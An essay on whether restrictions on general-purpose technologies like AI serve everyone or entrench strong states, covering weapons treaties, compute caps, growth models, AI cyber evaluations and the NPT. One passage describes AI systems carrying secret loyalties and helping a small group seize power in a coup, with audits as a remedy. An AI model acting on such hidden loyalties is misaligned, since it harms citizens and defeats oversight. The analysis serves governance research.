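# Restricting general-purpose technologies for the benefit of all, and the risk that the restrictions favour the strongest

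## What it means to restrict a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving and makes further inventions possible. Electricity and computing are the standard examples, and many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be another. Such a technology has many civilian uses. It can also give whoever leads in it power over others, because much of what enriches an economy also strengthens its armed forces. Governments have restricted several powerful technologies for this reason, including nuclear energy and toxic chemicals, and are now debating how far to restrict AI.

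The first argument in that debate is that a technology of this kind needs governing for the benefit of all, because otherwise the holders of the strongest capabilities will dominate. Domination here means being able to interfere with others at will and unchecked, whether or not one does so, so even a benevolent hegemon dominates. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 promised that space would benefit every country, and the Charter of the AI company OpenAI made a similar promise. The second argument is that domination is a real danger but restrictions may not prevent it. Strong states write the rules, exempt their own forces, run less risk when they cheat and do most of the enforcing. A badly made restriction can therefore make their dominance more secure by giving it legal backing.

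Restricting AI could benefit everyone and still favour the strongest states, so much depends on what exactly is restricted. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, fear that AI could give its creator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat all others combined, and that the creator would use it to rewrite the international order. They want governance by consent before that can happen, but they conclude that the most feasible kind of international regime would harden the division between great powers and small ones.

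### General-purpose and dual-use technologies

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, set out criteria for it, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate in plain language. The technology should spread to most sectors, get better over time and so keep lowering costs for its users, and make new products and processes easier to invent.

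A dual-use technology has both civil and military applications, which is different from being general-purpose. Chlorine is dual-use, since factories depend on it and armies have killed with it, but it is not a general-purpose technology. Nearly all general-purpose technologies are dual-use, however, because armies also need things like electricity and computers.

Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish the depth of a technology's effects from their breadth. Nuclear weapons were deep and narrow because they transformed warfare but affected few other sectors. Early information technology was broad and shallow, raising productivity a little in many places. They expect frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, to be both deep and broad. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, gave an early example of what this could mean when they used their AI tools to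 search for toxic molecules. Within hours, and without any special weapons equipment, they had a list of 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules that the software predicted to be far more toxic than VX.

### Restrictions on use, access and capability

A use restriction limits what a technology may be used for. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to make and keep toxic chemicals for industry or medicine, but not for chemical warfare.

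An access restriction is a rule about who may have a technology or its inputs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium, by tracking the chips and keeping them away from "rogue actors". An access restriction that aims to stop a technology from spreading to those who do not yet have it is usually called non-proliferation.

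A capability cap limits how powerful a technology anyone may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure the size of a training run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would be monitored. The cap could not undo past training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, and many of them are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For these models, the draft would ban only further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

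The three kinds of rule distribute power differently. A use restriction, if everyone follows it, leaves everyone with the technology. An access restriction lets some have the technology and keeps it from others. A cap falls hardest on the leader, who would otherwise have gone furthest, which is one reason leaders resist caps.

These kinds of restriction mix in practice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a cap on the compute (chips and processing power) allowed in one training run. Governments would enforce it either by using licences and export controls to limit who can obtain the hardware, or by building limits into the hardware itself. Under the first method, a cap that applies to everyone depends on an access restriction, which gives whoever grants the licences a power that the cap alone would not.

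### Forbidding purposes instead of substances

Many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods, so negotiators defined the treaty's ban on these weapons by purpose, whatever the substance involved. This rule is called the general-purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose technologies.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements and publishes, counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. For example, police may use tear gas on a riot, but an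 army that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the convention.

The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which direct verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. The schedules do not define what is illegal. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* cites chlorine, which is on no schedule, as a chemical that attackers have recently used. Because the definition depends on intent, the ban does not go out of date when new chemicals are invented. If someone synthesised one of the 40,000 molecules from the drug company's search in order to poison people, it would be a chemical weapon even if it had been unknown until then.

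The Biological Weapons Convention follows the same logic. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 states parties. They undertake never to hold biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes (quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*).

The drawback of this method is that intentions are hard to inspect, so type and quantity have to stand in for them. A few grams of a nerve agent are plausible in a laboratory that tests gas masks, but a warehouse of it is not. This proxy works tolerably well for chemicals but less well for computing, where the same number of the same chips can train a model for designing medicines or one for designing poisons. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that a regime which tries to sort acceptable uses of computing power from unacceptable ones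 will detect violations later than a regime which bans every run above a fixed size. A cap is easier to check than a use restriction but cruder, because it bans harmless uses along with harmful ones.

### Why controls on chips can reach the user

Supporters of access restrictions on AI often compare it to uranium, with some justification. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the similarities in detail. Enriching uranium and training a large model both require expensive facilities and produce something with safe and harmful uses. Outsiders can also measure both, uranium by its level of enrichment and training by its number of operations. Chips may even be easier to restrict than nuclear goods, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single supplier, while each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear suppliers' group controls has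 between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The comparison between uranium and AI chips is weaker when it comes to how they are used. Uranium in bulk is used mainly to make electricity or bombs. Inspectors can follow it from the mine through the enrichment plant to the reactor, and their work ends there. Electricity is the general-purpose technology in this chain, and nobody needs to watch the people who use it. An AI chip is itself general-purpose. Its owner, or whoever rents time on it, decides what it does, so a government that wants to separate dangerous computing from the rest may have to look at what the chip's users are computing.

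How far restrictions reach the public depends on the scale of computing they cover. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends leaving small-scale computing unregulated. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind. It discusses a threshold of 10^26 operations for a single model, set by an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Buying that much computing would have cost at least 100 million dollars, which no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would spend, so a rule at that level affects only a handful of large companies.

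But thresholds tend to fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a halt to dangerous AI development might therefore have to cover more and more computing over time. Under the draft treaty described above, monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, ten thousand times below the executive order's threshold. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that much computation in about a week, at a cost of roughly 15,000 dollars at the 2024 rental price of about 5.60 dollars per chip per hour. Many university groups and small firms spend as much, and the draft could give monitoring staff access to their training data, subject to restrictions. The uranium analogy is a fair guide to regulating the largest data centres, but it becomes a poor one if the threshold has to keep falling.

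### Who governs, and at which stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and by whether the enforcers intervene during the technology's development, spread or use. The table lists their nine types, with some of their examples.

| Stage | Subnational bodies enforce | States enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Professional guardrails on research (the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA) | National verification (Biological Weapons Convention) | International verification (Chemical Weapons Convention) |
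| Proliferation | Publication norms | Non-proliferation regime (export controls) | International monopoly (the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal of 1946 for atomic energy, which failed) |
| Deployment | Soft law, such as professional standards | National standards (the EU's AI Act) | International regulation (World Trade Organization) |

Caps roughly correspond to the first row, access restrictions to the second, and use restrictions to the third. The two weapons conventions don't fit neatly into one row because they prohibit certain purposes but bind states from development onwards.

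People who think a technology is very dangerous usually want to intervene early, because an early rule leaves time to add other safeguards if it fails. A state that does not know whether it will win a race also has a self-interested reason to want rules that protect the losers. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that once a state grows confident of winning, it will want less governance, or governance that keeps newcomers out. When it is clear who is ahead, the leader's support for a rule may therefore be evidence that the rule will favour the leader.

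They think only four arrangements are viable for the military sectors of states. The first, which they call NPT+ after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, confines the technology to a small club, adds norms about how the members use it, and compensates the states outside. The second is intrusive monitoring of AI development in every country, with either states or an international agency enforcing the limits. The third is an international monopoly, in which a single body controls the most advanced technology. The fourth is hegemony, in which one actor pulls ahead and stays there.

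They judge the club the most feasible of the multilateral options, partly because powerful states support non-proliferation more readily than schemes that don't reinforce their position. Limits that also bind the powerful have a much weaker record, and the three scholars find no clear case of major powers giving up a potent military technology for which they had no substitute. Equal limits could also give more competitors a reason to cheat, because a cap that holds them close together could leave more of them within reach of the next breakthrough. This is a serious objection to caps, but it assumes that the leader would otherwise pull permanently ahead, and nobody yet knows whether AI works like that.

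### When a state keeps a rule

Whichever arrangement states choose, each of them will sometimes have a reason to break it. A simple condition captures the calculation. Let g be what a state gains by breaking the rule, p the chance that others catch it in time, b the shared benefits it would then lose, and s the punishment it would suffer. Breaking the rule brings g and costs, on average, p(b + s). A self-interested state therefore keeps the rule if

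g ≤ p(b + s).

Suppose that g = 10 and b = 6, in any unit of value, and that p = 0.5. If the other states can impose a punishment of s = 16, the expected loss is 0.5 × (6 + 16) = 11. That exceeds the gain of 10, so the state complies. A second state has signed the same text and faces the same inspectors, but it is too strong for anyone to punish, so s = 0. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is less than the gain, so it breaks the rule.

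Better inspection alone would not stop the strong state from cheating in this example. Even if detection were certain, the state would gain 10 by cheating and lose only 6. Cheating would remain worthwhile until the shared benefits rose to 10 with certain detection, or to 20 with the original even chance of detection.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a verification regime has to detect a violation in time, before it shifts the balance of power, and that other states must then be able to stop it. The danger is breakout, in which a state quickly gains a forbidden capability, openly or in secret, before others can respond. With a sufficiently powerful technology, one successful breakout might make later retaliation impossible, reducing s to 0 for a state that was previously weak enough to punish.

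The condition leaves out several influences on compliance, including reputation, norms, domestic law and fear. A state too strong for sanctions may still want other governments to trust it to keep its agreements. It loses that trust only if others find out it cheated, so one could count the loss as part of s. Norms and domestic law add to the right-hand side without being multiplied by p, because an official who thinks a weapon abhorrent, or who obeys a national statute against it, holds back whether or not a foreign inspector is watching. In the example, a restraint worth 7 would be enough to make the unpunishable state comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that few countries have built nuclear weapons even as the barriers fell, and they credit international norms with a significant part of this. Fear makes compliance less likely, because a state that suspects its rival of cheating will value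 the forbidden capability more. If the suspicion is mutual, g rises for both.

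## How a lead in a powerful technology can become power over others

The argument that an ungoverned technology leads to domination depends on four claims: that someone gains a lead in the technology, that the lead grows or at least lasts, that its holder converts it into military or economic force, and that other states fail to counter that force by catching up or combining. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24%. But the claims are not independent, because a lead that grows quickly also leaves other states less time to combine. Anyone who expects fast growth should therefore expect weaker resistance too.

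### Decisive strategic advantage and unused power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that if progress near the end were fast, the first developer of a superintelligent machine might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control of the world. Rival projects are usually months or years apart, so if AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman in days, the leader would finish before the runner-up began. If the change took many years, several projects would be going through it at once. Governments with an advantage sometimes don't use it for conquest, because they dislike large gambles or cannot coordinate their own officials, but Bostrom doubted that these obstacles would restrain an AI with goals of its own.

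The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to worry about a technological leader even if it never uses its power against others. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination, and his standard case is a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but he could whenever he liked, so the slave watches the master's moods and flatters him. Pettit later extended the idea to relations between states. Domination requires much less than a decisive strategic advantage. A country that could shut down its neighbour's power grid at will, with nobody to stop it, dominates that neighbour even if it could never defeat the rest of the world.

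Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), objects that if unused power is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, because some large group of other people could always combine against them. A defender of Pettit can answer that such a group would first have to form and agree, while a master only has to decide. Domination would then come in degrees, and be worse when fewer people have to cooperate to use the power.

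### Growth and the speed of copying

Suppose one country produces 25% of world output and everyone else 75%. A new technology lets the leader's output grow 15% a year while everyone else's grows 3%. The ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's starts at 1/3 and rises each year by a factor of 1.15/1.03, or about 1.117. It reaches 1 when 1.117^t = 3, which takes about ten years. The leader then produces half of world output, and its share keeps rising if nothing else changes.

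Now suppose that the others copy the technology and follow the same path four months later. The ratio rises from 0.333 to about 0.346 over those four months, then stops because everyone is growing at 15%. The leader's share rises from 25% to about 26% and stays there.

Copying therefore decides the outcome in this example, but a four-month delay before the others copy matters more when growth is faster. The table repeats the calculation for faster growth, with the same delay.

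| Growth made possible by the technology | Leader's eventual share of world output |
|---|---|
| 15% a year | 26% |
| Output doubles every year | 29% |
| Output doubles every two and a half months | 50% |
| Output doubles every month | 84% |

No economy has ever grown at anything like the rates in the last two rows. Whether one could is part of the question that Tom Davidson takes up in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that he calls speculative. Davidson imagines AI that can do all human work, physical as well as mental. An economy could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In his simplest model a country's output at time t is

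Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. If one country starts out twice as large as another, the smaller will only have doubled its output by the time the equation sends the larger country's to infinity. Real economies would hit physical limits first, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much at all.

According to Davidson, the rest of the world could outgrow a leader with only a quarter of world output by forming a bloc, because countries that trade with each other grow like a single larger economy. To prevent this, the leader or its own bloc would need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Cutting off trade would be expensive,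 because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a government might accept a brief loss in return for lasting economic superiority.

Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Followers can imitate what the leader had to discover, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. A superintelligent American system might direct workers in German factories, and much of the new machinery would then be built outside the United States and stay there. The profits could still go to American firms, which might eventually buy the factories. Still, Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely form is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export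 controls on AI chips.

If he is right, ordinary commerce works against economic domination, and restricting access may make that domination possible. The weak point of his argument, given in the table, is that spying, hiring and reverse engineering have so far happened at a human pace. If the leader's progress became many times faster than that, copying might not keep up even without any restriction.

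Davidson also describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was far ahead could claim most of the rest, along with the raw materials of the solar system, and would keep both even after everyone else had caught up technologically.

It is unclear whether any government would try to outgrow the world. The American Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which led the industrialising countries to grow faster than the others, and describes "American AI dominance" as the administration's aim. It lists innovation, infrastructure and deregulation as the means. These would help the United States grow but would not by themselves stop anyone from copying it.

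### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first to invent a general-purpose technology matters less than adopting it widely. Such technologies take decades to raise productivity across an economy, and the country with enough ordinary engineers to put them to use gains most. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through more of its industries, and became the leading economy. A century later Japan excelled in electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because its firms adopted computers more widely.

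If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in building the best model will matter little, and a country with no frontier model can still do well. But Ding's cases are about slow economic change, and they may not apply to AI for two reasons. A military technology can matter before an economy has absorbed it, as nuclear weapons did. AI might also supply the skilled labour that earlier technologies had to wait for, in which case it would spread faster than the decades they took.

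Wide adoption can also entrench a leader. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two rival economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. He ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values because nobody knows the true ones. In some, copying and slow investment closed the gap. In others, the leader's widespread use of AI produced experience that improved the technology and profits that paid for more hardware, and a modest early lead became overwhelming. This could happen even without AI that improves itself. The follower could do much more to prevent it while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, so the simulations show that this outcome is possible but give little idea of how likely it is.

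### War before the shift

Other states may act before they know whether a lead will give its holder power over them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains how an expected shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off. Both states lose something by fighting, so there is usually some division of the disputed goods that they would both prefer to war. But a rising state cannot credibly promise to respect today's division once it is stronger.

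Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years. If they fight, each side loses 1 and the winner takes the whole territory. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but from next year one of them will have an 80% chance. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year. After that, the rising state only has to offer it what it could expect from fighting later, which is 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8. The declining state attacks because waiting would give it at most 1.8 in total.

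The rising state and the declining state would both do better with a permanent half share, worth 5 to each. But next year the rising state could expect 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 from a war and only 4.5 from keeping its promise, and the declining state knows this. An agreement to share power over AI would face the same problem if one party expected to become much stronger while the agreement was in force.

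Fearon's argument does not depend on the feared domination actually happening. If enough governments believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, that belief alone could lead to war. So even someone who thinks a technological lead would not end in domination has a reason to want some form of governance.

Nuclear weapons make it harder to turn an economic lead into control. North Korea has a very small economy, yet nobody can invade it without risking a nuclear strike. A country with 90% of world output would run the same risk if it attacked any nuclear power, unless its technology could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles or intercept the warheads. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a RAND workshop whose participants thought AI might undermine nuclear stability fairly soon, even between the United States and China. AI that did so could still fall far short of letting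 a country disarm an opponent safely.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its lead was about as complete as a lead can be, so these years are the best historical test of whether a lead in a powerful technology becomes power over others.

The American government first proposed to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 called for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. Under his version, the permanent members of the Security Council would have no veto over the punishment of violators, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban the bomb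 and destroy existing stocks first, then settle the controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge to make more. The plan won a majority in the UN's atomic energy commission at the end of 1946 but went no further.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which forbade sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain started its own programme and tested a weapon in 1952. Spies had given the Soviet Union much of the design, and it tested a weapon in August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most probable date.

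The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to rule the world, or even to get its way in Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman responded to the blockade with an airlift.

One explanation is that the monopoly was less powerful than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had only nine bombs in July 1946 and fifty in July 1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army, meanwhile, could have overrun much of western Europe.

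A shortage of bombs cannot fully explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, because it also held back in the early 1950s, when it had over a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union had far fewer. By then the Soviet Union could have struck back at American allies. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of 1950, rejected a preventive war partly because an attack would probably not force a surrender and partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. Misjudgement may also have contributed, because officials who believed that the American monopoly would last had less reason to fight before it ended, as Fearon's argument implies.

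Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the Americans with restraint and see no reason to assume that the first developer of transformative AI would show the same. The record is consistent with restraint, but also with the United States lacking the means to exploit its lead, and a single case is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The bomb also did nothing to speed up American economic growth. AI might speed up growth in the economy that has it, and once a developer has trained a model it can make copies at little cost, so the scarcity that limited the United States in 1948 may not recur.

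### Who leads in AI, and by how much

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) shows how few places can build the most advanced AI. Of the seventeen leading publicly traded AI companies at the end of 2025, eleven are headquartered in the United States and two in China. The five biggest American builders of data centres planned to spend about 775 billion dollars in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and each machine costs at least 220 million dollars.

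These figures show that a lead exists, but no country controls the whole supply chain. Taiwan leads in making the chips that American companies design, and South Korea specialises in memory. China produces 99% of the world's gallium, which high-performance semiconductors need. A country that tried to cut off the others would have to replace what they supply, and they could retaliate in the meantime. Model developers also compete for the lead. The World Bank counts at least 94 companies that developed foundation models (the large models on which other applications run) between 2018 and 2024, and the best-performing model has changed several times since early 2025.

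In the growth example, the outcome depended on how long others took to catch up. For AI models, that delay can be measured. The research organisation Epoch AI compares the best closed models, which are available only through their developers, with the best open-weight models. On its general capability index, the open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026, about the same gap as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average of three months for October 2025, so the open models have not been closing the gap. In October 2026, Epoch put the lag in cyberattack and defence at six to seven months.

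A lag of a few months is short compared with the American nuclear monopoly, and at today's rates of economic growth it would barely change anyone's share of world output. But the lag is an imperfect measure of power. It covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best system for internal use would be further ahead than the measured lag. Downloading a model is also much cheaper than running millions of copies of it, which requires the data centres that the leaders own. Developers may also stop releasing open models, and the World Bank finds that the open share of newly released notable models has been falling since 2020.

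Open release matters because it spreads control of a technology as well as its use. The World Bank expects most poorer countries to gain more from adopting and adapting other people's AI than from building their own, which agrees with Ding. But it also warns, in a passage quoted by the Financial Express, that concentration could leave them "dependent on technologies they do not control". A country that rents a foreign model may grow as fast as its supplier and still be dominated in Pettit's sense, because the supplier can cut off its access, which would not be possible if the country had downloaded the model.

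### Cyberattack as a measure of force

Cyberattack is one way to turn an AI lead into force, and the only one with good public measurements. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks and records how long the same tasks take human experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released after that estimate exceeded the trend.

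AISI also simulates whole company networks for models to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulation so far, a well-protected network in which the designers had deliberately left no way in. Two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to figures in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by the faster model cost 168 dollars.

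The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. Coercing a state would also take much more than breaking into one company.

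The results suggest that a small lead can matter more than an average lag implies. If one model never succeeds at a hard target and its successor always does, whoever has the successor can do something nobody else can for a few months, until others catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. At the rate of progress AISI measured, a follower four to seven months behind could do tasks about a third to a half as long as those the leader could do.

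That lag gives the holders of the best models months to repair their own systems, and to attack others, before the same capability spreads. Who gets access first therefore matters, and governments have begun to intervene. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. The capability eventually reaches criminals as well as weaker states, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Wider access therefore raises the risk of attacks by many actors, even as it lowers the risk that one actor dominates.

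### Companies and small groups

The leader in AI could be a company rather than a state. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world and judges it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to acquire more machines and factories than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. A company that started with $1 trillion worth and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. Davidson first thought this too fast, because he estimated that the number of machines would take about a year to double after AI matched human abilities. He later found faster growth more plausible. He adds that the company's own government would have strong reasons to intervene.

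A small group could also use AI to take over a state from within, as Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check if they obeyed only a head of state or the head of a company. The three researchers also worry that a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

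The argument applies only if AI becomes much more capable and reliable than it is today. Even then, courts, rival agencies and competing companies would all have chances to stop a plot before it succeeded. The proposals for keeping those checks strong are to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with a coup, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. The last proposal conflicts with the usual aim of non-proliferation. If a government confines the strongest AI to one secure project, perhaps shared with its allies, foreign rivals will find it harder to steal, but a would-be dictator will need the cooperation of fewer people.

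## Rules that bind some states and exempt others: the nuclear bargain

A restriction can favour strong states by giving them a legal right to do what it forbids to others. The choice of which states to exempt usually reflects who was powerful when diplomats drafted the text. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the most important example, because almost every country has accepted it and its record is long enough to judge. Governments had already tried unequal rules on older weapons.

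### Rifles and battleships

In 1890 seventeen governments, most of them European, signed the General Act of the Brussels Conference. According to its full title in U.S. Statutes at Large's *General act between the United States of America, and other powers*, its purposes were to repress the African slave trade and restrict imports of firearms, ammunition and spirits into a defined zone. According to the British text in The Gazette, the zone covered most of Africa, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean and from the 20th parallel north, in the Sahara, to the 22nd parallel south, near the southern border of today's Zimbabwe. Importers had to deposit guns in warehouses under colonial supervision, and officials were to release modern rifles to few people besides travellers and trusted individuals. Africans could still buy flintlock muskets. The colonial governments remained free to arm their own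 troops as they liked.

Slave raiders did use imported guns, so the humanitarian purpose was real. But *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm, 2021) finds that the ban also "served joint imperial interests" while Europeans were dividing up the continent. *Zoning Control* (2022) argues that the act was, for colonial governments, the necessary counterpart of the Berlin Act of 1885, which had set rules for claiming African territory. Such a restriction works only if the suppliers cooperate, and these did not. Ethiopia lay inside the zone, yet its emperor, Menelik II, obtained modern rifles from French, Russian and Italian sources, and in 1896 his army destroyed an Italian army at Adwa.

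The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship and battlecruiser tonnage at different levels for different states. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan had asked for a ratio of 7 to America's 10. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 6 if pressed, so the American negotiators held out for that figure. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

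This cap restrained the strongest party too. American industry could have outbuilt Japan by far more than 5 to 3, and Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio partly for that reason, but many Japanese officers considered it a national humiliation. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. The treaty was probably better for Japan than an unlimited naval race, but Japanese resentment of the lower limit helped to end it.

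### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks of each side

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts mentioned nuclear disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pressed for a binding article on disarmament and got one, but the superpowers had already set the treaty's framework.

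Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as reproduced by UNODA, forbids nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a state without them to make any. It does not limit how many the nuclear-weapon states build for themselves. Under Article II, every other party promises not to make nuclear weapons or accept them from others.

Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. But no party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment for peaceful use to a non-nuclear-weapon state, inside or outside the treaty, unless the material is under safeguards.

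Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and promises them technical cooperation. Article V offers cheap nuclear explosions for civil engineering, a technique that never became practical. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

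Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it cannot join as a nuclear-weapon state unless the parties amend the treaty. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, so each of the five can veto any change to its own privileged status.

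The states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and opened their facilities to inspectors. In exchange they got the same promise from their neighbours, the right to civilian nuclear power, and a commitment to disarmament from the five states with weapons. The five also agreed not to spread their weapons, which they mostly had no wish to do. According to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, the five gained legitimacy under international law in return.

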